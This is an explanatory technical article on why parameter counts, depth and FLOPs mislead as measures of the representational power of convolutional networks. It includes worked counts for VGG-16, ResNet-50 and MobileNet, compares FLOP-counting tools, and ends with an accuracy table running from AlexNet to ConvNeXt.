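# Parameters, depth and FLOPs as measures of convolutional networks, and why they mislead about representational power

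## Convolutional networks and the meaning of representational power

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that computes its output by sliding small filters over the input, layer after layer. Training adjusts the numbers inside the filters, while the arrangement of the layers, called the architecture, stays fixed. Papers and software libraries usually describe an architecture by its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its depth (the layers with weights on the longest path from input to output) and its FLOPs (the arithmetic operations needed to process one image). A network can be powerful in several senses, and these counts track some of them much better than others, although readers often treat the counts as measures of power in general.

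Two networks from 2014 show how parameters, depth and FLOPs can mislead. VGG-16, from the University of Oxford, has 138.4 million parameters. GoogLeNet, from Google, has 6.6 million, about one twenty-first as many. Yet on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, VGG-16 labels 71.6% of images correctly and GoogLeNet 69.8%. Those figures come from PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the documentation of the image library torchvision. VGG-16 also needs ten times as much arithmetic, but GoogLeNet is deeper, with 22 layers to VGG-16's 16.

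### The parts of a convolutional network

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. VGG-16 takes images 224 pixels high and 224 wide, so its input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional layer works on these grids with a kernel (or filter), a small block of weights set by training. In VGG-16 every kernel covers 3 × 3 pixels and all the input channels, so each kernel in the first layer has 27 weights, plus one extra number called the bias. The layer places the kernel on a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number under it, adds up the products and the bias, and writes the total into an output grid. It repeats this across the input to fill the grid, which is called a feature map. A kernel with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right gives zero on an evenly lit patch and a large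 positive number where the patch brightens from left to right, so its feature map marks vertical edges.

Each layer has many kernels, and each kernel produces its own feature map. VGG-16's first layer has 64 kernels, so the second layer receives 64 channels. A layer's width is the number of channels it produces. The stride is the distance a kernel moves between positions. With a border of zeros around the input (padding), a stride of 1 keeps the grid the same size, and a stride of 2 halves its height and width.

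The kernel uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. In a fully connected layer, every output unit has its own weight for every input number, so a single unit on the raw image would need 150,528 weights where the kernel needs 27. Weight sharing does not reduce arithmetic in the same proportion, because the layer multiplies by each of the 27 weights at all 50,176 positions. It also restricts what the layer can compute, since a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears.

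Stacking convolutional layers makes each output depend on a larger patch of the input. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) point out in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, the paper that introduced VGG, that this patch is 5 × 5 for two stacked 3 × 3 layers and 7 × 7 for three.

Pooling layers shrink the grids. Max-pooling with a 2 × 2 window and a stride of 2 keeps the largest of every four numbers and has no weights. VGG-16 pools five times, which reduces the grid from 224 × 224 to 7 × 7, and then applies three fully connected layers with 4096, 4096 and 1000 units, the last having one unit for each ImageNet category. The first of these layers has about 103 million weights. GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) describe in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, instead averages each of its last 1024 feature maps into a single number and has only one fully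 connected layer. Most of the 132-million-parameter gap between the two networks comes from this difference in their final layers.

Convolutional networks apply a nonlinear function between the layers with weights, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has no parameters. Many networks since 2015 also use batch normalisation. During training, it subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps the signal from fading or exploding over many layers and adds a few parameters. PyTorch also lists a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which has 73.4% accuracy, and its parameter count still rounds to 138.4 million.

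The residual connection is a shortcut around a few layers. If $x$ is the input to a block and $\mathcal{F}(x)$ is what the block's two or three layers compute from it, the block's output is

$$y = \mathcal{F}(x) + x .$$

When all the weights in $\mathcal{F}$ are zero, the block outputs its input unchanged. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) built ResNets from these blocks, with up to 152 layers on ImageNet. The identity shortcut adds no parameters and almost no arithmetic. When a block changes the number of channels, $x$ and $\mathcal{F}(x)$ have different shapes, so the shortcut either pads $x$ with zeros or passes it through a 1 × 1 convolution.

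A forward pass runs one image through the whole network, from pixels to 1000 scores, and the highest score gives the predicted label. Training consists of many forward passes on labelled images, and after each batch every weight is adjusted slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The labelled images come from ImageNet, and nearly everyone uses the version from an annual competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. It has 1000 categories, about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Some categories are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct, and top-5 error is the share whose correct label is not among the five highest-scoring labels. The competition ranked entries by top-5 error. "Accuracy"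 on its own means top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images.

### Representational power as a set of functions

Fix an architecture and choose a value for every parameter. The result is one particular function from images to scores. Change the values and, usually, the function changes. The representational power of the architecture is the set of all functions it can produce this way. Berner, Grohs and colleagues, in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, write it as

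$$\mathcal{F}_a = \{\Phi_a(\cdot,\theta) : \theta \in \mathbb{R}^{P}\},$$

where $a$ is the architecture, $\theta$ is a list of values for its $P$ parameters, and $\Phi_a(x,\theta)$ is the output for input $x$. Many authors call the same thing expressivity. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as the effect of depth, width and layer type on the functions a network can compute.

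One architecture is at least as powerful as another if its set of functions contains the other's, but often neither set contains the other, so architectures can't always be ranked the way numbers can. $P$ also counts adjustable values rather than functions, and many settings of $\theta$ give the same function. In an extreme example from Berner and colleagues, setting the last layer's weights to zero makes every architecture output a constant, whatever its other weights are.

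A toy example makes this concrete. Take a layer that turns two numbers into two numbers by multiplying with a 2 × 2 matrix, with no bias and no ReLU. It has four weights and does four multiplications. Now stack two such layers, with

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&7\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying $W_1$ and then $W_2$ gives the same result as applying the single matrix $W_2W_1$. This holds for any pair of square matrices of the same size, and any single matrix $M$ is also a two-layer network with $W_1 = M$ and $W_2$ the identity. The two-layer network therefore has twice the parameters, depth and multiplications of the single matrix but represents the same set of functions.

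Representational power can even shrink as depth increases. A single layer that maps two numbers to two has four weights and uses four multiplications. A network that maps two numbers to one and back to two has the same counts and twice the depth, but unlike the single layer, it cannot compute the identity, because the one number in the middle cannot preserve both inputs.

Placing a ReLU between the two full layers leaves all three counts unchanged. With both matrices set to the identity, the network now computes $\max(0,x)$ on each coordinate, which no matrix can do. But with only two units in the middle, some nonzero inputs always give zero after the ReLU, so the network can no longer compute the identity on the whole plane. Each network can therefore compute functions that the other cannot, despite their identical counts.

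Linear networks are useless for photographs, but they make it easy to separate what a network can represent from how it learns. Depth adds no expressive power to a linear network, but Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) show in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that it changes how the network trains. The error stays nearly flat for long periods and then drops suddenly, and the network learns the strongest relationships between input and output first. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that a hidden layer also makes the learning problem non-convex, meaning that the error surface is no longer a simple bowl.

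### Four things that representational power is not

A function belongs to the set if suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same general point, that expressivity does not ensure trainability. Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain networks, without shortcuts, of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The 34-layer network can match the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the added layers pass their input through unchanged, so its lowest possible training error is no higher. Yet it had the higher *training* error throughout training, and its top-1 validation error was 28.54%, against 27.94% for the 18-layer network. With shortcuts added, and no extra parameters, the 34-layer network reached 25.03%. The VGG team had earlier met a milder form of the problem. They first trained an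 11-layer network and used some of its layers to initialize the deeper ones, but later found that a better random initialization made this unnecessary.

Generalisation is how well performance on the training data carries over to new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same architecture on true and random labels. They used a small Inception network (a relative of GoogLeNet) with 1,649,402 parameters and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The network fitted the training set perfectly in both cases. It got 86–89% of the test images right with true labels, depending on the data augmentation and weight decay, but only 9.78% with random labels, which is chance. Both trained networks compute functions in the set the architecture can represent, so neither that set nor any count taken from the architecture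 can distinguish them. A fully connected network with slightly more parameters, 1,735,178, also fitted the true labels perfectly but got only 52–53% of the test images right.

Learning theory puts these pieces into one inequality. In the form that Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*,

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat\phi)-\mathcal{L}^* \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{app}+2\,\mathcal{E}_{sta}+\mathcal{E}_{opt}.$$

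The left side is the trained network's expected loss (its average loss on new data) minus the lowest loss any function could reach. The approximation error $\mathcal{E}_{app}$ is the amount by which the best function in the architecture's set misses that lowest loss. The statistical error $\mathcal{E}_{sta}$ is the largest gap, over the whole set, between loss on the training sample and loss on new data. The optimisation error $\mathcal{E}_{opt}$ is the amount by which training missed the lowest training loss available in the set. Enlarging the set cannot raise the first term or lower the second. Validation accuracy reflects the total error, so it does not by itself show whether the set is large or small. The bound can be very loose. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, splits the error in much the same way and warns that an analysis allowing arbitrary weights in a fixed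 architecture is often insensitive to the data.

A network's capability on a task depends on how it is trained and used, as well as on its architecture. PyTorch publishes two sets of weights for ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers. Both have the same architecture and 25.6 million parameters, but their accuracies are 76.1% and 80.9%. The difference comes from the training recipe and is more than twice the gap between VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The test procedure also affects the result. Szegedy and colleagues report a top-5 error of 10.07% for one GoogLeNet applied once to each image, and 7.89% when they averaged its predictions over 144 crops of the image.

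Robustness is how well accuracy holds up on images that are perturbed, corrupted or from another source. Top-1 accuracy on the ordinary validation set cannot measure this, because two functions in the same function set may agree on all 50,000 validation images and still disagree on blurred copies of them.

### Why people use the counts anyway

The three counts are practical because anyone can calculate them from the architecture without training or running the network. In 2014 Simonyan and Zisserman needed two to three weeks to train a single network on four graphics processors, but its parameters can be counted by hand in a few minutes.

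Researchers also use these counts to limit computation and to make controlled comparisons, and neither use assumes that a larger count means a more powerful network. Szegedy and colleagues designed most of their models to stay within 1.5 billion multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition, the unit behind most published "FLOPs") so that the networks would be practical in real use. Kaiming He and colleagues could credit their 34-layer residual network's improvement over the plain version to its shortcuts because the two had the same number of parameters, depth and width, and almost the same amount of arithmetic.

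Model tables print parameters, depth and FLOPs beside accuracy, which can lead readers to treat these counts as measures of representational power. How much do the counts indicate about the functions a convolutional network can represent? When they predict a property such as accuracy, speed or robustness, do they do so across unrelated designs, or only among networks built to the same plan?

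## Counting parameters, operations and layers

All three counts follow from the shapes of a network's layers, so anyone can check most published figures by hand. Figures for the same network still disagree, sometimes by a factor of two, because people use the same name for different quantities.

### Formulas for the common layers

Take a convolutional layer with $C_{in}$ input channels and $C_{out}$ kernels of $k \times k$ pixels, whose output grids are $H$ high and $W$ wide. Each kernel has $k^2 C_{in}$ weights and one bias, so the layer's parameter count is

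$$P = k^2 C_{in} C_{out} + C_{out}.$$

To produce one output number, the layer multiplies $k^2 C_{in}$ inputs by as many weights and adds up the products. That takes $k^2 C_{in}$ multiply-adds, which many papers call MACs, for multiply-accumulate operations. The layer produces $H W C_{out}$ output numbers, so in total it needs

$$M = k^2 C_{in} C_{out} H W$$

multiply-adds. Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, a paper on small networks for phones, give the same formula. Apart from the biases, $M$ is $P$ multiplied by $HW$, the number of positions at which the layer applies its kernels. The parameter count depends on the kernels alone, while the operation count also depends on the size of the grid.

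If a layer's input is $N$ pixels wide, its kernels are $k$ pixels wide, its stride is $s$ and it adds $p$ columns of zeros on each side, its output is $\lfloor (N-k+2p)/s \rfloor + 1$ pixels wide. Johnson (2022) applies this formula in *Lecture 8* of a University of Michigan course to the first layer of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The layer has 64 kernels of 11 × 11 pixels, a stride of 4 and padding of 2, so an input 227 pixels wide gives an output 56 pixels wide. It has 23,296 parameters and needs 72.9 million multiply-adds. With a stride of 1, the output would be 221 pixels wide and the layer would need 15.6 times as many multiply-adds, with the same number of parameters.

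The other common layers are special cases. A grouped convolution divides the input channels into $g$ equal groups and applies each kernel to only one group, which divides both weights and operations by $g$. A depthwise convolution makes each of its $C$ channels a separate group with its own kernel. A 1 × 1 convolution sets $k = 1$, so it mixes the channels at each position without using neighbouring pixels. A fully connected layer with $I$ inputs and $O$ outputs uses each weight once.

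| Layer | Weights | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard convolution | $k^2 C_{in} C_{out}$ | $k^2 C_{in} C_{out} H W$ |
| Grouped convolution | $k^2 C_{in} C_{out} / g$ | $k^2 C_{in} C_{out} H W / g$ |
| Depthwise convolution | $k^2 C$ | $k^2 C H W$ |
| 1 × 1 convolution | $C_{in} C_{out}$ | $C_{in} C_{out} H W$ |
| Fully connected | $I O$ | $I O$ |

Biases add one parameter for each kernel or output unit.

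### VGG-16 by hand

VGG-16's second convolutional layer has 64 input channels and 64 kernels of 3 × 3 pixels. That makes 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights and 64 biases, or 36,928 parameters. The layer applies its weights at all 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions, which takes 1.85 billion multiply-adds.

The first fully connected layer takes the last feature maps as a single list of 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers and has 4096 output units. It has 102,764,544 parameters, nearly 2800 times as many as the second convolution. But it uses each weight only once, so it needs 103 million multiply-adds, one eighteenth as many as that convolution.

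| VGG-16 layers | Output | Parameters | Multiply-adds (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions 1–2 | 224 × 224 × 64 | 38,720 | 1,936 |
| Convolutions 3–4 | 112 × 112 × 128 | 221,440 | 2,775 |
| Convolutions 5–7 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 1,475,328 | 4,624 |
| Convolutions 8–10 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 5,899,776 | 4,624 |
| Convolutions 11–13 | 14 × 14 × 512 | 7,079,424 | 1,387 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4096 | 102,764,544 | 103 |
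| Fully connected 2 | 4096 | 16,781,312 | 17 |
| Fully connected 3 | 1000 | 4,097,000 | 4 |
| Total | | 138,357,544 | 15,470 |

VGG-16's first fully connected layer accounts for 74% of the network's parameters but only 0.7% of its arithmetic, while the second convolution accounts for 0.03% and 12%. The totals behind these percentages agree with the 138.4 million parameters and 15.47 billion operations that PyTorch lists.

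Convolutions with very different parameter counts can also need the same number of operations. In VGG-16, each of the first three pooling layers halves the grid's height and width, and the next convolution doubles the number of channels. A 3 × 3 layer with equal numbers of input and output channels then has four times as many weights as its counterpart before the pooling, but is applied at a quarter as many positions. Convolutions 2, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 therefore each need 1,849,688,064 multiply-adds, although their weights rise from 36,864 in convolution 2 to 2,359,296 in convolution 10.

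### Depthwise separable layers

Designers of small networks often replace a standard convolution with a depthwise separable convolution, which is a depthwise convolution followed by a 1 × 1 convolution. For a 3 × 3 layer with 256 input and 256 output channels on a 14 × 14 grid, the standard version has 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights and needs 115.6 million multiply-adds. In the replacement, the depthwise part has 9 × 256 = 2304 weights and the 1 × 1 part has 256 × 256 = 65,536, for a total of 67,840 weights and 13.3 million multiply-adds. Both counts fall by a factor of 8.7.

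Howard and colleagues derive the general ratio of the new cost to the old one:

$$\frac{k^2 C_{in} H W + C_{in} C_{out} H W}{k^2 C_{in} C_{out} H W} = \frac{1}{C_{out}} + \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

With 3 × 3 kernels and many channels, the ratio approaches one ninth. The 1 × 1 convolution accounts for nearly all of the remaining operations and weights, including 97% of the weights in the 256-channel example. In MobileNet as a whole, 1 × 1 convolutions account for 95% of the multiply-adds and 75% of the parameters.

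The depthwise separable layer also computes a different set of functions. Without a nonlinearity between its two parts, it is a standard convolution whose kernels must all apply the same 3 × 3 pattern to a given input channel and may differ only in how strongly they weight it. The standard layer can then compute every function the separable layer can, but not the reverse. MobileNet puts a ReLU between the two parts, and then each layer can compute some functions that the other cannot. The ratio of 8.7 measures the reduction in weights and arithmetic, not how much the set of functions changes.

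### Image size

The number of operations in a convolutional layer is proportional to the number of pixels in the input image, but the number of parameters doesn't depend on image size. Howard and colleagues trained the same MobileNet on images 224, 192, 160 and 128 pixels wide. It has 4.2 million parameters at every size, but the multiply-adds fall from 569 million to 418, 290 and 186 million. They also report the effect of successive reductions on a single 512-channel layer. Making it depthwise separable cuts the multiply-adds from 462 million to 52.3 million and the parameters from 2.36 million to 0.27 million. Removing a quarter of its channels then leaves 29.6 million multiply-adds and 0.15 million parameters. Shrinking the grid from 14 × 14 to 10 × 10 roughly halves the multiply-adds, to 15.1 million, without changing the number of parameters.

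Borji (2021) uses ResNet-152 as an example in *Enhancing sensor resolution improves CNN accuracy given the same number of parameters*. The network has 60.2 million parameters and needs 11.56 billion multiply-adds for a 224 × 224 image. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples the multiply-adds but adds no parameters.

Fully connected layers can make a network's parameter count depend on image size. In VGG-16, each unit of the first such layer has a weight for every number in the last feature maps, so the layer has 103 million weights for 224 × 224 images and would need 411 million for 448 × 448 images. ResNets avoid this by averaging each final feature map to a single number, as GoogLeNet does.

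Operation counts should be reported with the image size, but tables do not always include it. PyTorch lists four sets of weights for RegNet_Y_16GF, a network with 83.6 million parameters. It gives 15.91 billion operations for three of them and 46.73 billion for the fourth. The larger count is 2.94 times the smaller, the increase expected from using images 384 pixels wide instead of 224.

### Multiply-adds, FLOPs and FLOPS

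A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers in floating-point format, which computers normally use for weights and pixels. VGG-16's second layer computes each output number with 576 multiplications, 575 additions to sum the products and one addition for the bias. That is 1152 operations, or two per multiply-add. Counted this way, one forward pass of VGG-16 takes 30.9 billion FLOPs.

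Textbooks on numerical computing and UT Austin's *Counting flops* use the strict count. So does *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, which gives $2mnk$ FLOPs for multiplying an $m \times k$ matrix by a $k \times n$ matrix. AIcrowd's *flop counting model*, the documentation of the counting tool Flopscope, gives $mnk$ for the same product. The counts differ because modern processors can execute a multiplication and the following addition as one instruction, the fused multiply-add, and some people count instructions.

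Papers and libraries for image recognition usually report the number of multiply-adds and label it FLOPs. The survey *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls this the general definition but notes a dispute over whether a multiply-add is one operation or two. In the forum thread *Questions about TorchVision MobileNet V2 GFLOPS in Pytorch website*, a user asks why torchvision lists MobileNet V2 at 0.3 billion FLOPs when the paper that introduced it reports 300 million multiply-adds, which should make 0.6 billion FLOPs. The user's arithmetic is right, but torchvision's figure is the number of multiply-adds.

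FLOPS with a capital S is a separate quantity, the number of floating-point operations a machine performs per second. The two are related by

$$\text{FLOPs} = \text{FLOPS} \times \text{time}.$$

In the 2026 guide's example, Nvidia's H100 chip has a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOPS, so it can perform at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in an hour. FLOPs are the operations a network requires, while FLOPS is the speed of the hardware. Torchvision nevertheless heads its column "GFLOPS" (G for giga, a billion), and Borji writes "FLOPS" throughout for an amount of work. Torchvision's table for networks that run on 8-bit integers repeats the same 4.09 for ResNet-50 under "GIPS", which normally stands for billions of instructions per second.

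If a table doesn't label its operation counts, the entries for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 can show which unit it uses. At an input resolution of 224 × 224, counts near 15.5 billion for VGG-16 and 4.1 billion for ResNet-50 are multiply-adds, and counts near 31 billion and 8.2 billion are FLOPs.

### What the counting tools include

Most people use software to count large networks, and programs differ both in whether they count a multiply-add as one operation or two and in how they treat biases, normalisation, activation functions and pooling. These items make up a tiny share of VGG-16's totals. The network has 13,416 biases among its 138 million parameters, and adding them takes about 13.6 million additions per image, under 0.1% of the multiply-adds. Borji's formula includes those additions but counts each multiply-add once, so its result is slightly above the lower of the two conventions. Borji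 also calculates that a 2 × 2 max-pooling layer on a 112 × 112 × 128 input, the size at VGG-16's second pooling layer, takes 1.6 million operations, about 0.01% of the network's total.

At test time, batch normalisation uses stored averages instead of the current batch's, so it becomes a fixed multiplication and addition for each channel. Software can merge these into the weights of the preceding convolution, which is why Johnson counts batch normalisation as adding no computation at test time. PyTorch lists VGG-16 at 15.47 billion operations with or without batch normalisation.

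The operation counts on PyTorch's model page are consistent with a short script in torchvision. The script covers only convolutions and matrix multiplications. According to a comment in the code, it counts multiplications and ignores additions and biases. Each multiplication is paired with an addition, so the result is the number of multiply-adds.

PyTorch has another counter, which counts each multiply-add as two operations. Its source code, in Gemfury's *flop_counter.py*, has nearly the same comment above the convolution formula, but the formula ends with a multiplication by two. On ResNet-50 this counter would therefore report about 8.2 billion, where torchvision's table has 4.09 billion. The doubling was added after a contributor pointed out, in the thread *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)* on PyTorch's developer forum, that an early version counted multiply-adds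 and that doubling the result made it agree with the counter in XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs. The official documentation, PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode*, also warns that an operation without a formula counts as zero unless it breaks down into operations that have one.

Facebook's fvcore library counts a multiply-add as one operation. Facebook's *Source code for fvcore.nn.flop_count* notes that "Flop is not a well-defined concept" and gives an example model with a 1 × 1 convolution from 3 channels to 10 on a 10 × 10 grid, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer from 1000 inputs to 10 outputs. The tool counts 3000 operations for the convolution, 10,000 for the fully connected layer and none for the ReLU, leaving out biases. By default, fvcore does count normalisation layers and one kind of average pooling. Facebook's object-detection library Detectron2 uses the same tool but configures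 it to skip batch normalisation, as Facebook's *Source code for detectron2.utils.analysis* shows, so two users of the tool can get different totals for the same network.

A third tool, ptflops, has two counting methods. PyPI's *Flops counting tool for neural networks in pytorch framework* describes an older method that goes through the network's modules and includes normalisation, activations and pooling, and a newer one that intercepts the underlying operations and counts only convolutions and matrix multiplications. For VGG-16, the older method gives 15.52 billion multiply-adds and the newer 15.48 billion, a difference of 0.3%. The minor operations make up a larger share of the total when the convolutions take less computation, so the difference rises to 1% for ResNet-50 (4.13 against 4.09 billion) and over 2% for the much smaller SqueezeNet (0.84 against 0.82 billion).

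| Tool | One multiply-add counts as | Operations included by default |
|---|---|---|
| Torchvision's script | 1 | Convolution, matrix multiplication |
| ptflops, newer method | 1 | Convolution, matrix multiplication |
| ptflops, older method | 1 | The same, plus normalisation, activations, pooling, upsampling |
| fvcore | 1 | Convolution, matrix multiplication, normalisation, upsampling, adaptive average pooling |
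| PyTorch's FlopCounterMode | 2 | Convolution, matrix multiplication, attention |

All of these tools use formulas that assume the hardware slides each kernel over the grid in the obvious way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note in their survey that Nvidia's cuDNN library has several ways to compute the same convolution, with different numbers of operations. A chip may therefore do a different amount of arithmetic than these formulas give.

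Parameter counts disagree too, though less often. GoogLeNet has 6.6 million parameters in PyTorch's table and 13.0 million in the table on ptflops's PyPI page. The difference of 6.4 million equals the size of two auxiliary classifiers, side branches that the network's designers added to help training and removed for testing. These would add only about 8 million multiply-adds, so the operation counts in the two tables (1.5 and 1.51 billion) hardly differ.

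### Three figures for ResNet-50

Kaiming He and colleagues reported 3.8 billion multiply-adds for ResNet-50 in 2015, while torchvision lists 4.09 billion. Most of the gap comes from a small change to the network. In three blocks, the original halves the grid's height and width in a 1 × 1 convolution, while torchvision's version does so in the 3 × 3 convolution that follows. Torchvision's 1 × 1 layer therefore works at four times as many positions, which adds 77 million multiply-adds in each of the three blocks without changing the parameter count or depth.

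The third figure, 2.0 billion, comes from a comparison of eight networks. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (Fischer and Pitts, 2026) reports it as the number of multiply-adds at 224 × 224, the resolution at which torchvision's version has 4.09 billion. The paper defines the count as the total over all convolutional layers in one forward pass, and equates one multiply-add with two FLOPs. By that definition VGG-16 should have 15.3 billion, the sum of the convolutional rows in the hand count above, but the paper's table lists 7.6 billion. Seven of the eight networks come out at about half of PyTorch's figure, while GoogLeNet has 1.5 billion in both the paper and PyTorch.

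The halving does not distort comparisons among the seven. Fischer and Pitts find that ResNet-50 needs roughly 80% fewer multiply-adds than VGG-19, and the reduction is nearly the same in PyTorch's numbers. The halving does change comparisons with GoogLeNet. VGG-16 needs five times as much arithmetic as GoogLeNet in Fischer and Pitts's table and ten times as much in PyTorch's.

Fischer and Pitts trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but they list 138 million parameters for VGG-16 and 25.6 million for ResNet-50, which are the counts for networks with 1000 output units. With ten output units, VGG-16 has 134.3 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 23.5 million.

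### Counting layers

A network's depth depends on what counts as a layer. The usual rule is to count only the convolutions and fully connected layers on the longest path. VGG-16 has one path, with 13 convolutions and three fully connected layers. ResNet-50 has one convolution at the start, 16 blocks of three convolutions each, and one fully connected layer, which makes 1 + 48 + 1 = 50.

The 50 in "ResNet-50" counts only the convolutional and fully connected layers on the longest path. Four of the network's shortcuts also contain a 1 × 1 convolution, which is not on that path, so the network has 54 convolutional and fully connected layers in all. A batch-normalisation layer with a learned scale and shift also follows each convolution, and counting these would bring the longest path to 99 layers. Layer counts can therefore be compared between networks only if they follow the same convention.

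In a network with parallel branches, the number of layers depends on whether one counts only the longest path or every branch. GoogLeNet consists largely of nine Inception modules, each of which sends its input through four parallel branches. The longest branch has two convolutions. With three convolutions before the modules and one fully connected layer at the end, the longest path has 3 + 18 + 1 = 22 layers, the number Fischer and Pitts list. GoogLeNet's designers also gave a depth of 22 layers, or 27 with pooling layers included. Counting every branch, the network has 57 convolutions, because each module has six.

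MobileNet's depth depends on whether a depthwise separable convolution counts as one layer or two. Howard and colleagues count the depthwise and 1 × 1 convolutions separately and get 28 layers. Counting each pair as one layer, because it replaces one standard convolution, would give 15.

Under all of these rules, two linear layers in a row have a depth of two, even with no nonlinear function between them. Depth is the length of a path through the network diagram, and some steps on that path add more representational power than others.

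### One forward pass and a whole training run

The operation count in a model table covers one forward pass on one image, but a single prediction can take many passes. Tables list GoogLeNet at 1.5 billion multiply-adds. When its designers averaged its predictions over 144 crops of an image, each final prediction took 144 times as many, or 216 billion.

One training step on one image takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass. After the forward pass, a backward pass works out how the error would change with every weight. For a convolution, PyTorch's counter includes two calculations in the backward pass, one for the layer's weights and one for its inputs, and each takes as many operations as the forward convolution. According to SemanticDiff's *Add torch.utils.flop_counter to TorchBench*, a note on a change to PyTorch's benchmark suite, fvcore counts only the forward pass,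 whereas PyTorch's own counter covers both.

A forward pass through ResNet-50 takes 4.09 billion multiply-adds, or 8.2 billion FLOPs, and a training step on one image takes about 24.5 billion FLOPs. Training for 90 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million images would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. An H100 could do that in 48 minutes at its full rated speed, although real training almost never reaches that speed.

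The total number of training operations grows in proportion to the number of passes over the data, which is set by the training recipe, not the architecture. PyTorch lists the same 4.09 billion operations per forward pass for both of its sets of ResNet-50 weights, although they were trained with different recipes.

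## Parameters, FLOPs and accuracy from AlexNet to ConvNeXt

Between AlexNet in 2012 and ConvNeXt in 2022, top-1 accuracy rose by more than 27 points, while parameters, multiply-adds and depth went up in some designs and down in others. The parameters, multiply-adds and accuracy in the table come from PyTorch's list of torchvision models. Some networks have several sets of weights, and every row uses the set labeled IMAGENET1K_V1. The list gives no depths, so the depth column counts the convolutional and fully connected layers on the longest path. Input images are 224 pixels wide for every network except EfficientNet-B7, which uses images 600 pixels wide.

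| Network | Year | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Depth | Top-1, IMAGENET1K_V1 weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 61.1 | 0.71 | 8 | 56.5 |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 138.4 | 15.47 | 16 | 71.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.6 | 1.50 | 22 | 69.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 2015 | 11.7 | 1.81 | 18 | 69.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 25.6 | 4.09 | 50 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 60.2 | 11.51 | 152 | 78.3 |
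| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 2016 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 18 | 58.1 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 2016 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 18 | 58.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 8.0 | 2.83 | 121 | 74.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2018 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 53 | 71.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 5.3 | 0.39 | 50 (82) | 77.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 2019 | 66.3 | 37.75 | 164 (274) | 84.1 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 2020 | 83.6 | 15.91 | 56 (92) | 80.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 2022 | 28.6 | 4.46 | 59 | 82.5 |
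| ConvNeXt-B | 2022 | 88.6 | 15.36 | 113 | 84.1 |

EfficientNet and RegNetY have two depths because each of their blocks contains a squeeze-and-excitation unit. The unit averages each channel to a single number, passes the averages through two small fully connected layers, and multiplies each channel by the resulting factor. The depth in brackets includes those two layers. Tan and Le (2019) count a whole block as one layer in *EfficientNet*, which gives EfficientNet-B0 a depth of 18.

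Ranking the networks by parameters, depth or FLOPs does not rank them by accuracy. AlexNet, ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B7 all have between 60 and 67 million parameters, but their accuracies are 56.5%, 78.3% and 84.1%. VGG-16, RegNetY-16GF and ConvNeXt-B all need between 15.3 and 16 billion multiply-adds, but ConvNeXt-B is 12.5 points more accurate than VGG-16. SqueezeNet and ResNet-18 are both 18 layers deep, but their accuracies differ by almost 12 points. Newer training recipes account for part of the gap between old and recent networks. The rest comes from design changes, most of which affected one count much more than the others.

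### Stacked 3 × 3 kernels and global average pooling

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, the first with 11 × 11 kernels, and three fully connected layers. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. In PyTorch's version, the fully connected layers hold 58.6 million of the 61.1 million parameters but account for only 8% of the arithmetic.

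The VGG networks replaced large kernels with stacks of 3 × 3 kernels. Three 3 × 3 layers cover the same input patch as one 7 × 7 layer. With $C$ channels throughout, the stack has $3 \times 9C^2 = 27C^2$ weights and the single layer has $49C^2$, or 81% more. The stack also applies three ReLUs instead of one.

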